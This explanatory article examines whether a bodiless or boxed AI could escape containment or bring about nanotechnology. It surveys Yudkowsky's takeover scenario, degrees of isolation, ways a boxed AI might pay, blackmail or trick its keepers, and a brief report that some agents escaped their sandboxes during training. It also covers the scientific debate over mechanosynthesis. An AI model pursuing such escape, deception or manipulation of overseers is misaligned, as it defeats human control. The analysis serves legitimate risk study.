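# Could an AI without a body build nanotechnology, and could an isolated AI escape by unforeseen routes?

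## What it means for an AI to be isolated and without a body

Two questions about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems with very little means of acting on the world. The first is whether an AI that controls no machinery, and can only send and receive information, could bring about advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The second is whether an AI that its makers have deliberately cut off from networks and people could escape by a route none of them had considered. Some researchers answer yes to both. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Many people who first hear these claims find them absurd, generally because a computer program has no arms or legs.

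*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post from April 2023, describes newcomers to the debate who dwell on a computer's lack of "arms and legs" and conclude that it cannot harm anyone. The post disagrees, but their view is a reasonable starting point, because the computers people know do nothing dangerous, and when one goes wrong somebody turns it off.

The economist Noah Smith developed the objection further in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, a 2023 post on his blog Noahpinion. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, and at that time they did so only when somebody prompted them. Smith argued that an LLM cannot get into a bank's systems unless engineers build and train it to. It can tell a person to do something, but there is "really no way" for it to tell a robot. An LLM could still persuade or instruct people, but Smith thought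 neither added much to the dangers people already pose to one another. He argued that cults and despots talk people into terrible things without AI, and that a model that began by talking its users into less harmful mistakes would put everyone on guard.

Three years later Smith took part of this back. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) he wrote that he had been right about chatbots but wrong about LLMs. A chatbot is only one way to use a language model. Computer code is also a language, and models learned to write it. Engineers then had them complete whole programming jobs without anyone prompting each step. This also undercuts the point about robots, since robots are controlled by code. But Smith still thinks AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years to come.

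### Bodies and contact

The arms-and-legs objection runs together two conditions, having no actuators and having no contact with the world. An actuator is any device that turns a signal into physical movement or change: a motor, a valve, a robot's gripper. A channel is any path by which what the AI computes can affect something outside its computer, whether or not anyone intended it to. An actuator under an AI's control gives it a channel, but plenty of channels involve no actuator in the ordinary sense. (Strictly speaking a screen turns signals into physical change as well, in the form of light. What matters about a screen is that somebody reads it.)

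A bodiless AI controls no robot, laboratory or other machine that moves matter, and can only send and receive information. An isolated AI is one that people have deliberately cut off from networks and from most or all human contact. Either condition can hold without the other. An AI that steers a welding arm in a factory with no outside connection is isolated but has a body of sorts, while a program that trades shares over the internet has no body but is not isolated. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the human example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Their bodies were of little use to them there, and they needed a way to get messages out.

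The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a similar line for practical reasons. Its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), which followed a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts the tools that developers attach to AI models into tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting. Only one of the seven types of tool for acting, "physical extensions", covers robots and laboratory equipment. The others include running code, operating a computer, logging in to accounts and making phone calls, all of which a model can do without a body. Under this classification, a program that places a phone call acts on its environment, as does one that moves a robotic arm. NIST meant the list as a shared vocabulary for developers and took no position on catastrophes.

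Containment, which many writers call boxing, means keeping an AI's influence within chosen limits by restricting its channels. Removing an AI's actuators closes only some of these channels.

### Four degrees of isolation

How much a bodiless AI can do depends on which channels remain. Most of the debate concerns one of four cases, which run from the most isolated to the least:

1. An AI with no output that anyone reads.
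2. An AI that exchanges text with a few keepers.
3. An AI with internet access but no machines.
4. An AI with a connection to laboratories or robots.

In the first case, a program runs on a computer with no network connection, and nobody ever looks at its results. It can change the contents of its own memory, but it has no person through whom it could do more. The isolation is still not quite perfect, because the computer's power use, heat and faint radio emissions vary with what it computes, which creates a few unplanned channels. The AI is also useless to its owner, who pays for the electricity and gets no answers. This case is mainly of interest as a limit, and it no longer applies once somebody opens a log file to check the program's progress.

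An AI that only exchanges text with a few keepers can influence what they believe, but side effects aside, it can affect the physical world only through what they are able and willing to do. Writers often call such a system an oracle because it only answers questions. Its answers may still have large effects if a keeper asks for a design and builds it, or asks for a program and runs it on another machine. A keeper might also let the AI out, a possibility Yudkowsky explored in his AI-box experiment, in which one person played the AI and another its guard. A public chatbot without tools fits this second degree of isolation awkwardly. It also only exchanges text, but it does so with millions of people, which makes it more likely that someone will do what it suggests.

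An AI with internet access no longer depends on whoever is guarding it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that it can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. That includes writing to strangers, opening accounts, buying things and paying people for jobs, and language models have already planned an event and invited human guests to it. The AI still needs other people or their equipment to act in the physical world, but it can choose which to use and try elsewhere when one person refuses. "No machines" at this degree means only that nobody has given the AI any. Many machines are connected to the internet, so the boundary with the fourth degree isn't sharp.

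An AI connected to laboratories or robots can move matter by command, without a person agreeing to each step. People still supply and repair the equipment, and its owners made the connection. Such an AI is no longer bodiless. It can act physically, and the only question is how much its particular machines can do.

The nanotechnology and escape questions involve different degrees of isolation. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, in which an AI gets people to carry out the first physical steps for it, assumes internet access. Arguments about escape concern whether an AI could reach the wider world when it has only a few keepers, or when nobody reads its output.

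Similar-sounding claims can assume different degrees of isolation. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, holds in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Yudkowsky and Soares go further in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, arguing that an AI is not really trapped as long as it can interact with users, because it could pay, blackmail, trick or just ask one of them for help. This is harder to defend if the users are a few trained keepers rather than the general public. An AI with no bank account can offer only its answers in return for help, and to blackmail a keeper it would need to know something damaging about a person it may know only through text. It could still trick its keepers or ask them for help, but how well that worked would depend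 on the keepers.

### Where deployed systems stand in 2026

When people first argued about boxed AIs, it was easy to imagine that an AI would normally run on a disconnected computer. It no longer is, because developers now build AI agents, which are language models with tools for reaching other software. According to the UK AI Security Institute, agents can now send emails, browse the web, run code and make payments, often with minimal human oversight.

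Merlin Stein, a researcher at the institute, measured the trend in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Stein collected 177,436 public tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting models to outside services. About 4,900 such tools existed in January 2025. Some of the tools only let an agent look something up or reason about it, while others let it change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Tools for changing things rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Over the same months, general-purpose tools, which give the agent access to a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% of downloads to 50%, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that let the agent act. A few of the tools, including some for steering drones, already belong to the fourth degree.

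Downloads are a rough proxy for use, because someone can install a tool without an agent using it. They also skew heavily towards programmers, with software development accounting for 90% of them. The public collection leaves out tools that companies keep to themselves, so it understates what agents can reach.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked at finished products instead. From 95 candidates, they picked 30 prominent agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. All 30 can alter things outside themselves, but only because the researchers required each agent to have write access to a computer. The Index therefore doesn't show what share of all AI systems can act. It does show that agents of this kind, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, are mainstream products that people can buy and use with little or no setup.

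The 30 agents in the Index vary widely in what they can reach. All five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages, and two of them, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, give the user no easy way to step in before a task is finished. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mostly on a company's own databases and office tools. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing, which means running the agent in a walled-off part of a computer, for only nine of the 30. They also note that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code that it wrote, whereas an agent can do the harm directly.

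So most deployed agents are at or near the third degree, and a few have gone beyond it. Full isolation is now a special case that a developer has to set up deliberately and then maintain. Maintaining it has proved difficult. In 2026, several OpenAI agents got out of their sandboxes during training and reached the internet.

### A capable system, hostile or indifferent

The arguments of Yudkowsky and others mainly concern a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, rather than the agents of 2026. None exists as of December 2026, though some forecasters give substantial odds to one before 2030. The question is what such a system could do from inside a computer if it existed and either worked against people or had no regard for them. Whether anyone will build one and what it would aim at are separate disputes, and one can want an answer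 whichever side one takes in them. Stein similarly separates a present-day agent's underlying model, which determines how prone the agent is to misbehave, from its tools, which determine whether the misbehaviour turns into harmful action.

The question covers indifferent AI as well as hostile AI because both could do the same harm. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of people who build a hydroelectric dam and drown the ants in an anthill there, though they have nothing against ants. The AI doesn't need to be conscious either. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing, because it keeps turning towards them.

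The supposition leaves open how much intelligence can accomplish physically. The definition of superintelligence covers only intellectual work, and being better at that work than any human does not make a chemical reaction run faster or make possible a machine that physics rules out. In the 2023 Noahpinion post, Smith compared people trying to predict a much smarter mind to his pet rabbits on a visit to the vet. The comparison is fair for prediction, since no rabbit could list what the vet might do next, but the vet still needs instruments and medicines that somebody had to test.

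## The argument from a data connection to nanotechnology

An AI without a body would need instruments, and if the ones it wanted didn't exist, it would need a way to get them built. Yudkowsky argues that it would send out a design, that people would make the first product without knowing what it was for, and that this product would then build better tools than any human has. He published the argument in 2008, restated it in 2022 and expanded it with Soares in 2025. The versions differ in how fast he expects this to happen and how much of a connection the AI needs.

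### Three versions

The first version of Yudkowsky's argument appeared in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He began with the speed of the human brain, whose fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and whose fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics would allow a brain that computed a million times as fast as a human one and so did a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

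Yudkowsky argued that an AI that at first relied on people for physical work need not stay limited to their speed, because no law of nature makes physical work slow. Individual molecular interactions take trillionths of a second or less, and the engineer Eric Drexler had calculated in 1992 that molecular manipulators could complete more than a million operations a second. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would devote all their ingenuity to building faster arms. He argued that a fast AI would be in the same position, and suggested that molecular nanotechnology could serve as its faster arms.

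In the scenario he then sketched, the AI designs molecules and sends the design to people who can make them. The first product is a crude molecular machine that takes instructions and builds better machines, which build better ones still. Yudkowsky imagined this taking "on the order of a week", starting when the AI could work out how proteins fold. The AI program AlphaFold has since made great progress on that problem. At a millionfold speed-up, the AI would have more than 19,000 years to think during that week. But it would spend much of the week waiting for people, and there would be time for only one or two deliveries, so the first product would have to work more or less as designed.

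He hedged the story heavily, calling it one imaginable pathway and only something he himself had thought of. He also warned readers about the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a more detailed story more probable, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

The second version, in Yudkowsky's 2022 post *AGI Ruin*, is shorter and much less tentative. He wrote that it would not be difficult for a sufficiently intelligent system with any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to gain overpowering capabilities that did not depend on human infrastructure. His usual example was nanotechnology, which he meant as a lower bound on what such a system could do. The example follows the 2008 outline but gives no timetable. It ends with "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and air.

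He also didn't say what counts as medium bandwidth. Elsewhere in the post he suggested that producing outputs people look at is probably enough, which would cover even an AI that only exchanges text with a few keepers. His example doesn't support that claim, because the AI in it has internet access, whereas an AI that can reach only its keepers has nobody else to ask if they refuse.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the third version. It is mostly about whether the machines are possible, with little on how an AI would get started. They point out that algae are already solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that can double their numbers in less than a day. In algae, as in all cells, ribosomes assemble proteins according to instructions. They regard this as a minimum for what is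 possible, because evolution can only modify what already exists, and because mostly weak forces hold a folded protein in shape. They think a superintelligence could use ribosomes to make tools that make stronger tools, and eventually achieve mechanosynthesis, which is making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts.

Yudkowsky and Soares set a looser timetable here than the 2008 chapter did. They assume a mind at least 10,000 times faster than a human one, rather than a million times faster, and accept that it would have to spend some time on physical tests. Their best guess is that the tests would not take very long, but they say this guess isn't critical to their book, whose takeover story doesn't use such machines.

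### Six premises

Yudkowsky never numbered his assumptions, but the conclusion needs at least six:

1. Such machines are physically possible.
2. The AI can design them.
3. It needs few or no experiments to get the design right.
4. Someone outside will do the physical work.
5. Nobody stops it in time.
6. The result is decisive, in that nobody can then defeat whoever controls the machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first premise at the greatest length. Besides algae, they cite a 1998 design by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel made of diamond or a similar crystal. By his calculations, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the body's tissues as the same volume of natural red cells. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the design might well fail, but use it to show how far biology is from the physical limits. Living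 cells prove that self-copying molecular machines can exist, but only calculations support the claim that anyone could make such machines out of diamond.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second premise more briefly. They think that engineering of this kind is mostly a matter of thinking, so a better thinker could do it. In *For FAI*, a forum discussion about whether nanotechnology was a good example to use, a researcher who devised new arrangements of atoms for a living doubted that a lack of cleverness was the only obstacle. Pulling individual atoms out of their bonds takes a great deal of energy, and the equations that describe them get much harder to solve with each additional particle.

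Peterson, Miller and Duettmann are more optimistic about design in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They worked with the Foresight Institute, which has a long-standing interest in nanotechnology, and they expected engineers to be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anybody could build it. If they are right, the second premise is probably true. But their reasoning also implies that engineers might have a finished design years before anybody has the tools to make it, and they thought the most advanced nanotechnology was still decades away.

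On the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares now defend a weaker claim than the 2008 scenario seems to require. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, they argue that an AI could run many complicated tests at once and make sense of the messy results by reasoning. They add that it might make devices that carry out experiments faster than people can. If they are right, the AI might still need many experiments but only a few rounds of waiting, which would serve its purpose just as well as needing few experiments. But a bodiless AI starts without such devices and would have to get them from somewhere.

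Yudkowsky mostly asserts the fourth premise. In his 2008 scenario, the AI needs to find at least one person it can pay, blackmail or fool. In his 2022 version, it bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI. With billions of people online, this condition isn't demanding if the plan requires only a little ordinary work from one person. If the design needs months of expert attention, the AI has to find a different kind of helper.

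The fifth premise depends on speed and secrecy. A week leaves people little time to notice anything. Peterson and colleagues were thinking mainly of human attackers, but they too concluded that existing methods of monitoring weapons would not detect the development of nanotechnology weapons. Satellites can help to spot a nuclear weapons programme, but not a few people working in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked. The two views are compatible, since Peterson and colleagues described the monitoring that existed, while titotal was considering what people could do if they tried.

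All three versions defend the sixth premise. In 2008 Yudkowsky held that once an AI had fast machinery, events would run at the AI's pace and people would be too slow to respond. In 2025 he and Soares put more weight on replication. They borrow from Drexler's work the idea of a factory that builds a copy of itself every hour. With unlimited energy and materials, one factory would become nearly 17 million within a day, so a lead of a few months could be enough to defeat every rival. Fast doubling isn't sufficient, though. Some bacteria double faster and have not taken over the world, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The sixth premise therefore needs machines much tougher or more versatile than bacteria, so it depends on the more ambitious reading of the first premise.

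### Multiplying the steps

The scenario needs all six premises, so its probability is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six has the same chance of holding once the earlier ones do:

| Chance of each step | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| 95% | 74% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

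Someone who thinks each step is likely can therefore still think the conclusion is unlikely. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, the scenario fails about three times in four. This calculation puts numbers on Yudkowsky's own warning about detailed stories, and titotal applies the same reasoning within a single premise, arguing that a process in which diamond-like machines build more of themselves has many steps and fails if any one of them is unworkable.

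Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineering needs only one success. Inventors designed many aircraft that could not fly, and this did not make flight impossible. An AI could likewise drop a plan that wasn't working and try another. Suppose, again for illustration, that it has ten independent routes and that each has a 5% chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one works is about 40%.

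Both calculations are less reliable than they look, because the steps and the routes are unlikely to be independent. An AI that could design the machines would probably also be good at planning experiments and persuading people, but people tend to judge each step separately and then multiply the probabilities. If there is an even chance that the AI is capable enough to succeed at each step 90% of the time, and an even chance that it succeeds only 10% of the time, each step has a 50% probability overall. All six steps then succeed about 27% of the time, whereas simple multiplication gave 1.6%.

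Some of the premises also make each other less likely. Getting the design right takes time and more experiments, which involve more laboratories and more people, any of whom might talk. An AI that hurries to avoid discovery is therefore more likely to get the design wrong. A person who estimated the third and fifth premises separately would miss this and arrive at too high a probability.

Having ten routes helps much less if they all share an obstacle. For example, all ten might need a type of self-copying machinery that turns out to be impossible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this machinery is possible, and that each route then has an even chance of working. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 10%, a quarter of the earlier figure.

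Alternatives also help with some premises more than others. An AI that fails to persuade one person can try someone else, and if one material is too difficult, it can look for another. But if physics rules out a machine, more willing helpers won't make it possible. Some of the routes that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind don't involve nanotechnology. Those routes make it more likely that an AI could do great harm, but they don't make this scenario more likely.

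### Kokotajlo and titotal put numbers on it

In a September 2023 essay, titotal, a physicist who simulates nanoscale materials for a living, reviewed attempts at mechanosynthesis on diamond, which had stalled before anybody managed to place even a few carbon atoms. At the current rate of research, titotal guessed, Drexler's nanofactories would take at least another 60 years, if they ever arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied in the comments that this missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could build them in a few years or less.

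Much of the exchange was about diamondoid. Chemists use the word for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but in the nanotechnology debate it covers any very stiff, diamond-like material.

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible in principle | about 80% | 0–10% |
| Self-copying machinery better than existing life is possible in some material | 95% | above 95% |
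| A million superintelligences would produce a very powerful nanofactory in a few years | about 50% | no figure, but probably not |
| They would produce one made of diamondoid | about 5% | no figure |

Kokotajlo's first and last figures are consistent because he thought diamondoid might be the best material in theory, but that finding a way to use it would probably take far more work than settling for something good enough. So although the two differed widely on whether diamondoid machines could exist, neither expected an AI's first nanofactory to be made of diamondoid.

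They agree less on the second row than it appears from their numbers. Kokotajlo was thinking of machinery dramatically more impressive than ordinary life that people could program to make all sorts of things. The physicist meant only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and claimed to have no idea how impressive it could get. Another commenter, Muireall, explained why the difference matters. Diamondoid is attractive because it is stiff enough for parts to go exactly where the designer wants them. Without that stiffness, parts drift, each step works only some of the time, and the machine needs other machines to repair it, much as in a living cell. Self-copying machinery of this sort might well be possible and still not provide the decisive advantage in the sixth premise.

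The remaining dispute was about speed. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of brilliant ideas, but was unsure whether experimental data or computing power would limit their progress. Titotal thought the limit would probably be experiments. An AI that relies on people in laboratories has to work at their pace, and to replace them it would need automated laboratories, which people would first have to build. Titotal thought this would take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than one, or a couple at most, if the AIs had an obedient nation at their disposal, because people could follow the AIs' instructions without having to understand them.

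Kokotajlo gave his 50% figure for AIs with an obedient nation to work with, which is very different from a single AI with a data connection. He assumed the fourth and fifth premises, that a great many people would do the physical work and that nobody would stop them. He never said that the AIs would work in secret, and he agreed that secrecy would probably make the job significantly harder, so his figure would presumably be lower for a single AI that had to hide what it was doing. He also admitted that he had made the number up, and suspected that his opponent had done the same.

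They also disagreed about whether the situation would arise. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030. titotal called this "a very wild claim" and doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, since some would surely betray the others to get help from humans. titotal also thought some of the obedient nation's citizens might warn someone.

Yudkowsky endorsed Kokotajlo's first reply in the comments that November. He said he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond atom by atom. Covalent bonds are strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. The new phrase does not specify a material, and critics have less to test because proteins also have covalently bonded backbones.

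Nanotechnology could take much longer than a week to develop and still arrive in far less than 60 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If nanotechnology advanced at that rate, the 60 years of work that titotal foresaw would fit into Kokotajlo's few years. It might advance more slowly, because faster thinking helps less in a field that has to wait for experiments than in one whose work is done on a computer.

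## Is self-replicating nanotechnology possible, and what has been built

A forecast of 60 years, or of a few, only makes sense if machines of this kind are possible at all. The answer depends on which nanotechnology one means, because people in this debate use the word for three quite different things:

| Kind | Does it exist? | What does it build? | Does it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines of living cells | Yes | Proteins, and whatever proteins can make | Yes, as part of a cell |
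| Engineered DNA and protein devices | Yes | Very little; some carry or release molecules | No |
| Stiff machinery made by mechanosynthesis | No, only a few single steps | In theory, a wide range of products | In theory |

Cells contain machines in a fairly literal sense. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, according to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that cells use as fuel, has a rotor driven by a flow of protons, like a water wheel in a stream. Engineered devices use the same materials for other purposes. Drexler's machinery would borrow very little from life. Its gears, bearings and arms would be like those in an ordinary factory, but made of very stiff materials and only a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across.

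### Drexler's proposal

In 1981, Drexler suggested that people who could design proteins could use them to make machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely, according to *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), an anniversary article on an alternative-science website. He published a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986 and a technical one, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks to see what clicks together. A ribosome instead joins ready-made amino acids in a specified sequence. Mechanosynthesis would be like pressing each brick into place by hand. A tool would hold a reactive fragment by a chemical bond, push it against a chosen spot until a new bond formed there, then pull away, leaving the fragment behind.

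*Nanosystems* calculates what such machines could do. One design of the kind it explores is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a molecule of haemoglobin. Drexler's computer designs use sliding diamond rods because, in 1992, rods were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale. He meant his figures to be conservative, and at least one was. His rough sketch of a robot arm called for millions of atoms, but a later design for a similar machine needed only 2,596. Nobody has built the gear or the arm, and the calculations are much more useful for predicting what such parts could do than for working out how to make them.

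The parts were meant for a factory. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that Drexler described it as a programmable machine, the size of a desktop or larger, that would assemble common molecules into whatever a data file specifies, as a 3D printer does with plastic. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the website of a project that set out to build one, adds that the machine would need electricity, cooling and simple hydrocarbons as raw material.

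A factory like that might be able to make every part of a second factory and still depend on outside supplies of gas and electricity. Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" would have to get their materials from the air and their power from sunlight. The claim that they could do so is much stronger, and proving that a desktop factory works would not establish it. Ventura makes a related point about vocabulary. A molecular motor need not be able to assemble anything, a machine that assembles one product need not be able to assemble others, and a factory need not reproduce itself, just as chip plants don't make chip plants.

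### The case that it is possible

Cells show that self-copying machinery can exist and that it can make hard materials as well as soft ones. Ribosomes produce only proteins, but some of those proteins gather calcium and phosphorus and lay them down as bone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that protein tools could make harder tools.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. A modern two-terabyte memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much as Feynman's cube, and its storage element is larger than the cube. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a natural example and a simple calculation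 can be a good guide to where engineering is heading. The example is also a reason for caution about dates, because after 67 years and enormous investment in small electronics, ordinary memory cards still fall short of what Feynman knew to be possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cells could be improved on, even after billions of years of evolution, because natural selection has to modify what already exists and needs each change to be useful by itself. If an improvement requires five genes at once, and a tenth of the population carries each of them, only one animal in 100,000 has all five, so selection can barely favor the combination. Selection is also slow. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage, which is large, takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. One result of these limits is the nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its larynx,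 which runs down the whole neck and back up.

Some participants in the *For FAI* discussion drew the opposite lesson from biology. One of them, a biologist, granted that life proves molecular machines can exist, but thought it also indicates what they have to be like. Living things are made from a few dozen standard building blocks, use a great deal of energy on upkeep and tolerate constant mistakes, with about one large protein in ten containing a wrong amino acid. Another commenter replied that birds were a poor guide to the prospects of flight, citing jets as evidence. The biologist partly agreed, but pointed out that jets depend on petroleum and heavy industry. Synthetic systems might likewise outdo cells by using electricity and parts made elsewhere.

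The jet shows that biology doesn't set the limits of performance. It isn't evidence that machines can self-replicate, because a jet can't make another jet.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are hollow carbon molecules. The two argued in print in 2003. *Mechanosynthesis: From Theory to Experiment*, a newsletter article for supporters of cryonics (many of whom hope nanotechnology will one day revive frozen patients), summarises Smalley's two objections. His "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and a machine could not control them all in so small a space. His "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool able to grip a reactive fragment might be unable to release it in the right place. He thought anything capable of guiding such a reaction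 would have to be very much like an enzyme, which would limit the machine to the water-based chemistry of living things.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His tools would carry a group of atoms already bonded together, so they would not need to grip each atom separately. The tool's shape and the limits on its movement would favour one reaction over the others. This answers the fat-fingers objection as Smalley put it. Whether a tool would release the atoms depends on the tool and the surface, and in 2003 neither man could cite an experiment that tested this.

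The US National Research Council said much the same in 2006, in a review Congress had ordered. According to the passages the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes, the reviewers thought that self-assembling molecules could produce simple materials and devices, but probably not complex objects in large quantities, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. They found that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of Drexler's alternative, since the published figures came from theory and no experiment supported them. They did not call it impossible, and they recommended experiments.

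### Stronger materials and better replicators

Another dispute is over how much better an artificial machine could be than a cell. Yudkowsky likens the weak forces that hold a folded protein in shape to static cling, and considers them at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. titotal objected that this makes biology sound much flimsier than it is. Strong covalent bonds run the length of the protein chain, and a protein that loses its shape when heated can often refold afterwards. Enzymes also work because they are flexible, so a stiffer one would not necessarily be better. Yudkowsky replied that a structure gives way at its weakest joints, however strong the rest is.

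The pseudonymous blogger bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, disputed the comparison with diamond. The strength of an object large enough to see depends mainly on how cracks spread through it, and much less on the strength of its bonds. bhauth cites diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick that broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, well short of the gigapascals that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to diamond. Carbon fibre is more reliable, and spider silk can have a higher tensile strength than steel. A commenter replied that someone who could control a material's fine structure could get close to its theoretical strength, and that bond strength would then be the limit. The commenter is probably right about machine parts a few thousand atoms across, since parts that small can be free of flaws. Strength is useful for armour and aircraft, but it is harder to see why it would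 make something a better replicator.

The more important disagreement is about why no animal has diamond bones. Yudkowsky suspects that evolution never produced the several simultaneous mutations required. bhauth thinks the obstacle is chemical, because adding carbon to diamond involves fragments so reactive that they need extreme conditions, which something the size of a cell could not contain. The ingredients of bone, by contrast, dissolve in water. One commenter, who knew some biochemistry, wondered whether enzymes could still do it, since they often join carbon atoms. bhauth answered that attaching a fourth neighbour to a carbon atom is especially hard, and the commenter came to agree that it would be very difficult.

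If bhauth is right, enzymes could not make the first diamond parts, so a plan to start with proteins and work up to diamond would need an intermediate material or a protein-built tool that works in a vacuum. titotal doubts that a protein machine would help much, because a "wiggly" biological robot would hold a tool less steadily than existing laboratory instruments do. Two tools that tend to stick together would also still do so, whatever was holding them.

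bhauth also doubts that any microscopic machine could beat cells at replicating. In water at ordinary temperatures, molecules shake so violently that an arm could not place anything accurately. Without liquid, small parts clump together, and a machine with a vacuum inside would leak whenever it took in raw material. It would still need something like enzymes to obtain energy and building blocks, and at that point the arms would be a superfluous attachment to a living cell. A commenter thought bhauth had considered the problems one at a time, when a designer could change several things together. For instance, electricity can cross the wall of a vacuum chamber without letting in any gas. The same commenter found it plausible that dry machines would copy themselves more slowly than the fastest living things, and suggested using them for products that biology can't make.

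Nobody in this dispute has found a law of physics that forbids a stiff, versatile replicator that runs on piped-in materials in a controlled chamber. Proponents offer calculations to support the possibility of a free-living version that outcompetes bacteria, while critics object on chemical grounds.

### Two carbon atoms

Robert Freitas, whose artificial blood cell Yudkowsky and Soares cite, and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle began planning a nanofactory in 2000. Their Nanofactory Collaboration grew to 25 participants in four countries by 2010. They planned to bond atoms by mechanical force, assemble the resulting parts under computer control, run huge numbers of assembly lines in parallel, and write the design software. They expected to sell nanofactories by 2030. They estimated that the work received the equivalent of about $200,000 a year until 2007, nearly all of it in donated time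 and equipment.

Most of the collaboration's output was theoretical. titotal highlights a paper by Mann and colleagues that simulated the simplest useful operation, placing a dimer (a pair of carbon atoms) on a diamond surface. There is practically no friction between single atoms, so a tool can hold them only by bonding to them. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, then ripping your hand away.

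In the simulation, the dimer attached easily to the surface because doing so lowered the energy by about 3 electronvolts (eV). (Breaking a single chemical bond typically takes a few eV.) Removing the tool meant overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 eV. A machine can supply that much by pulling, but it can't control which bonds break. The dimer needed less energy to come off the diamond with the tool than to stay behind, so it would most likely come off. Placement failed in four out of five simulated attempts with a tip containing germanium, and in all of them when silicon replaced the germanium.

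This result quantifies Smalley's sticky finger problem. A later paper from the project disputed it, reporting that in a more advanced simulation the germanium tip left the dimer behind every time. titotal found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state, but did not claim to know enough about that type of simulation to judge. The original paper had also found that two loaded tools would fuse if they met, and that hydrogen torn from one tool's surface could ruin the other. Whichever simulation was right, the method still had to be tested by experiment.

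### Ten months on diamond

The only experimental team to join the project was that of Philip Moriarty, a sceptical physicist at the University of Nottingham. In 2004 he had called even the dimer reaction "practically near-impossible". In 2005, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he told a panel of nanotechnology advocates that nobody had yet performed a mechanosynthesis experiment. He still thought the idea was worth testing, and a British research council funded the work from 2008 to 2013.

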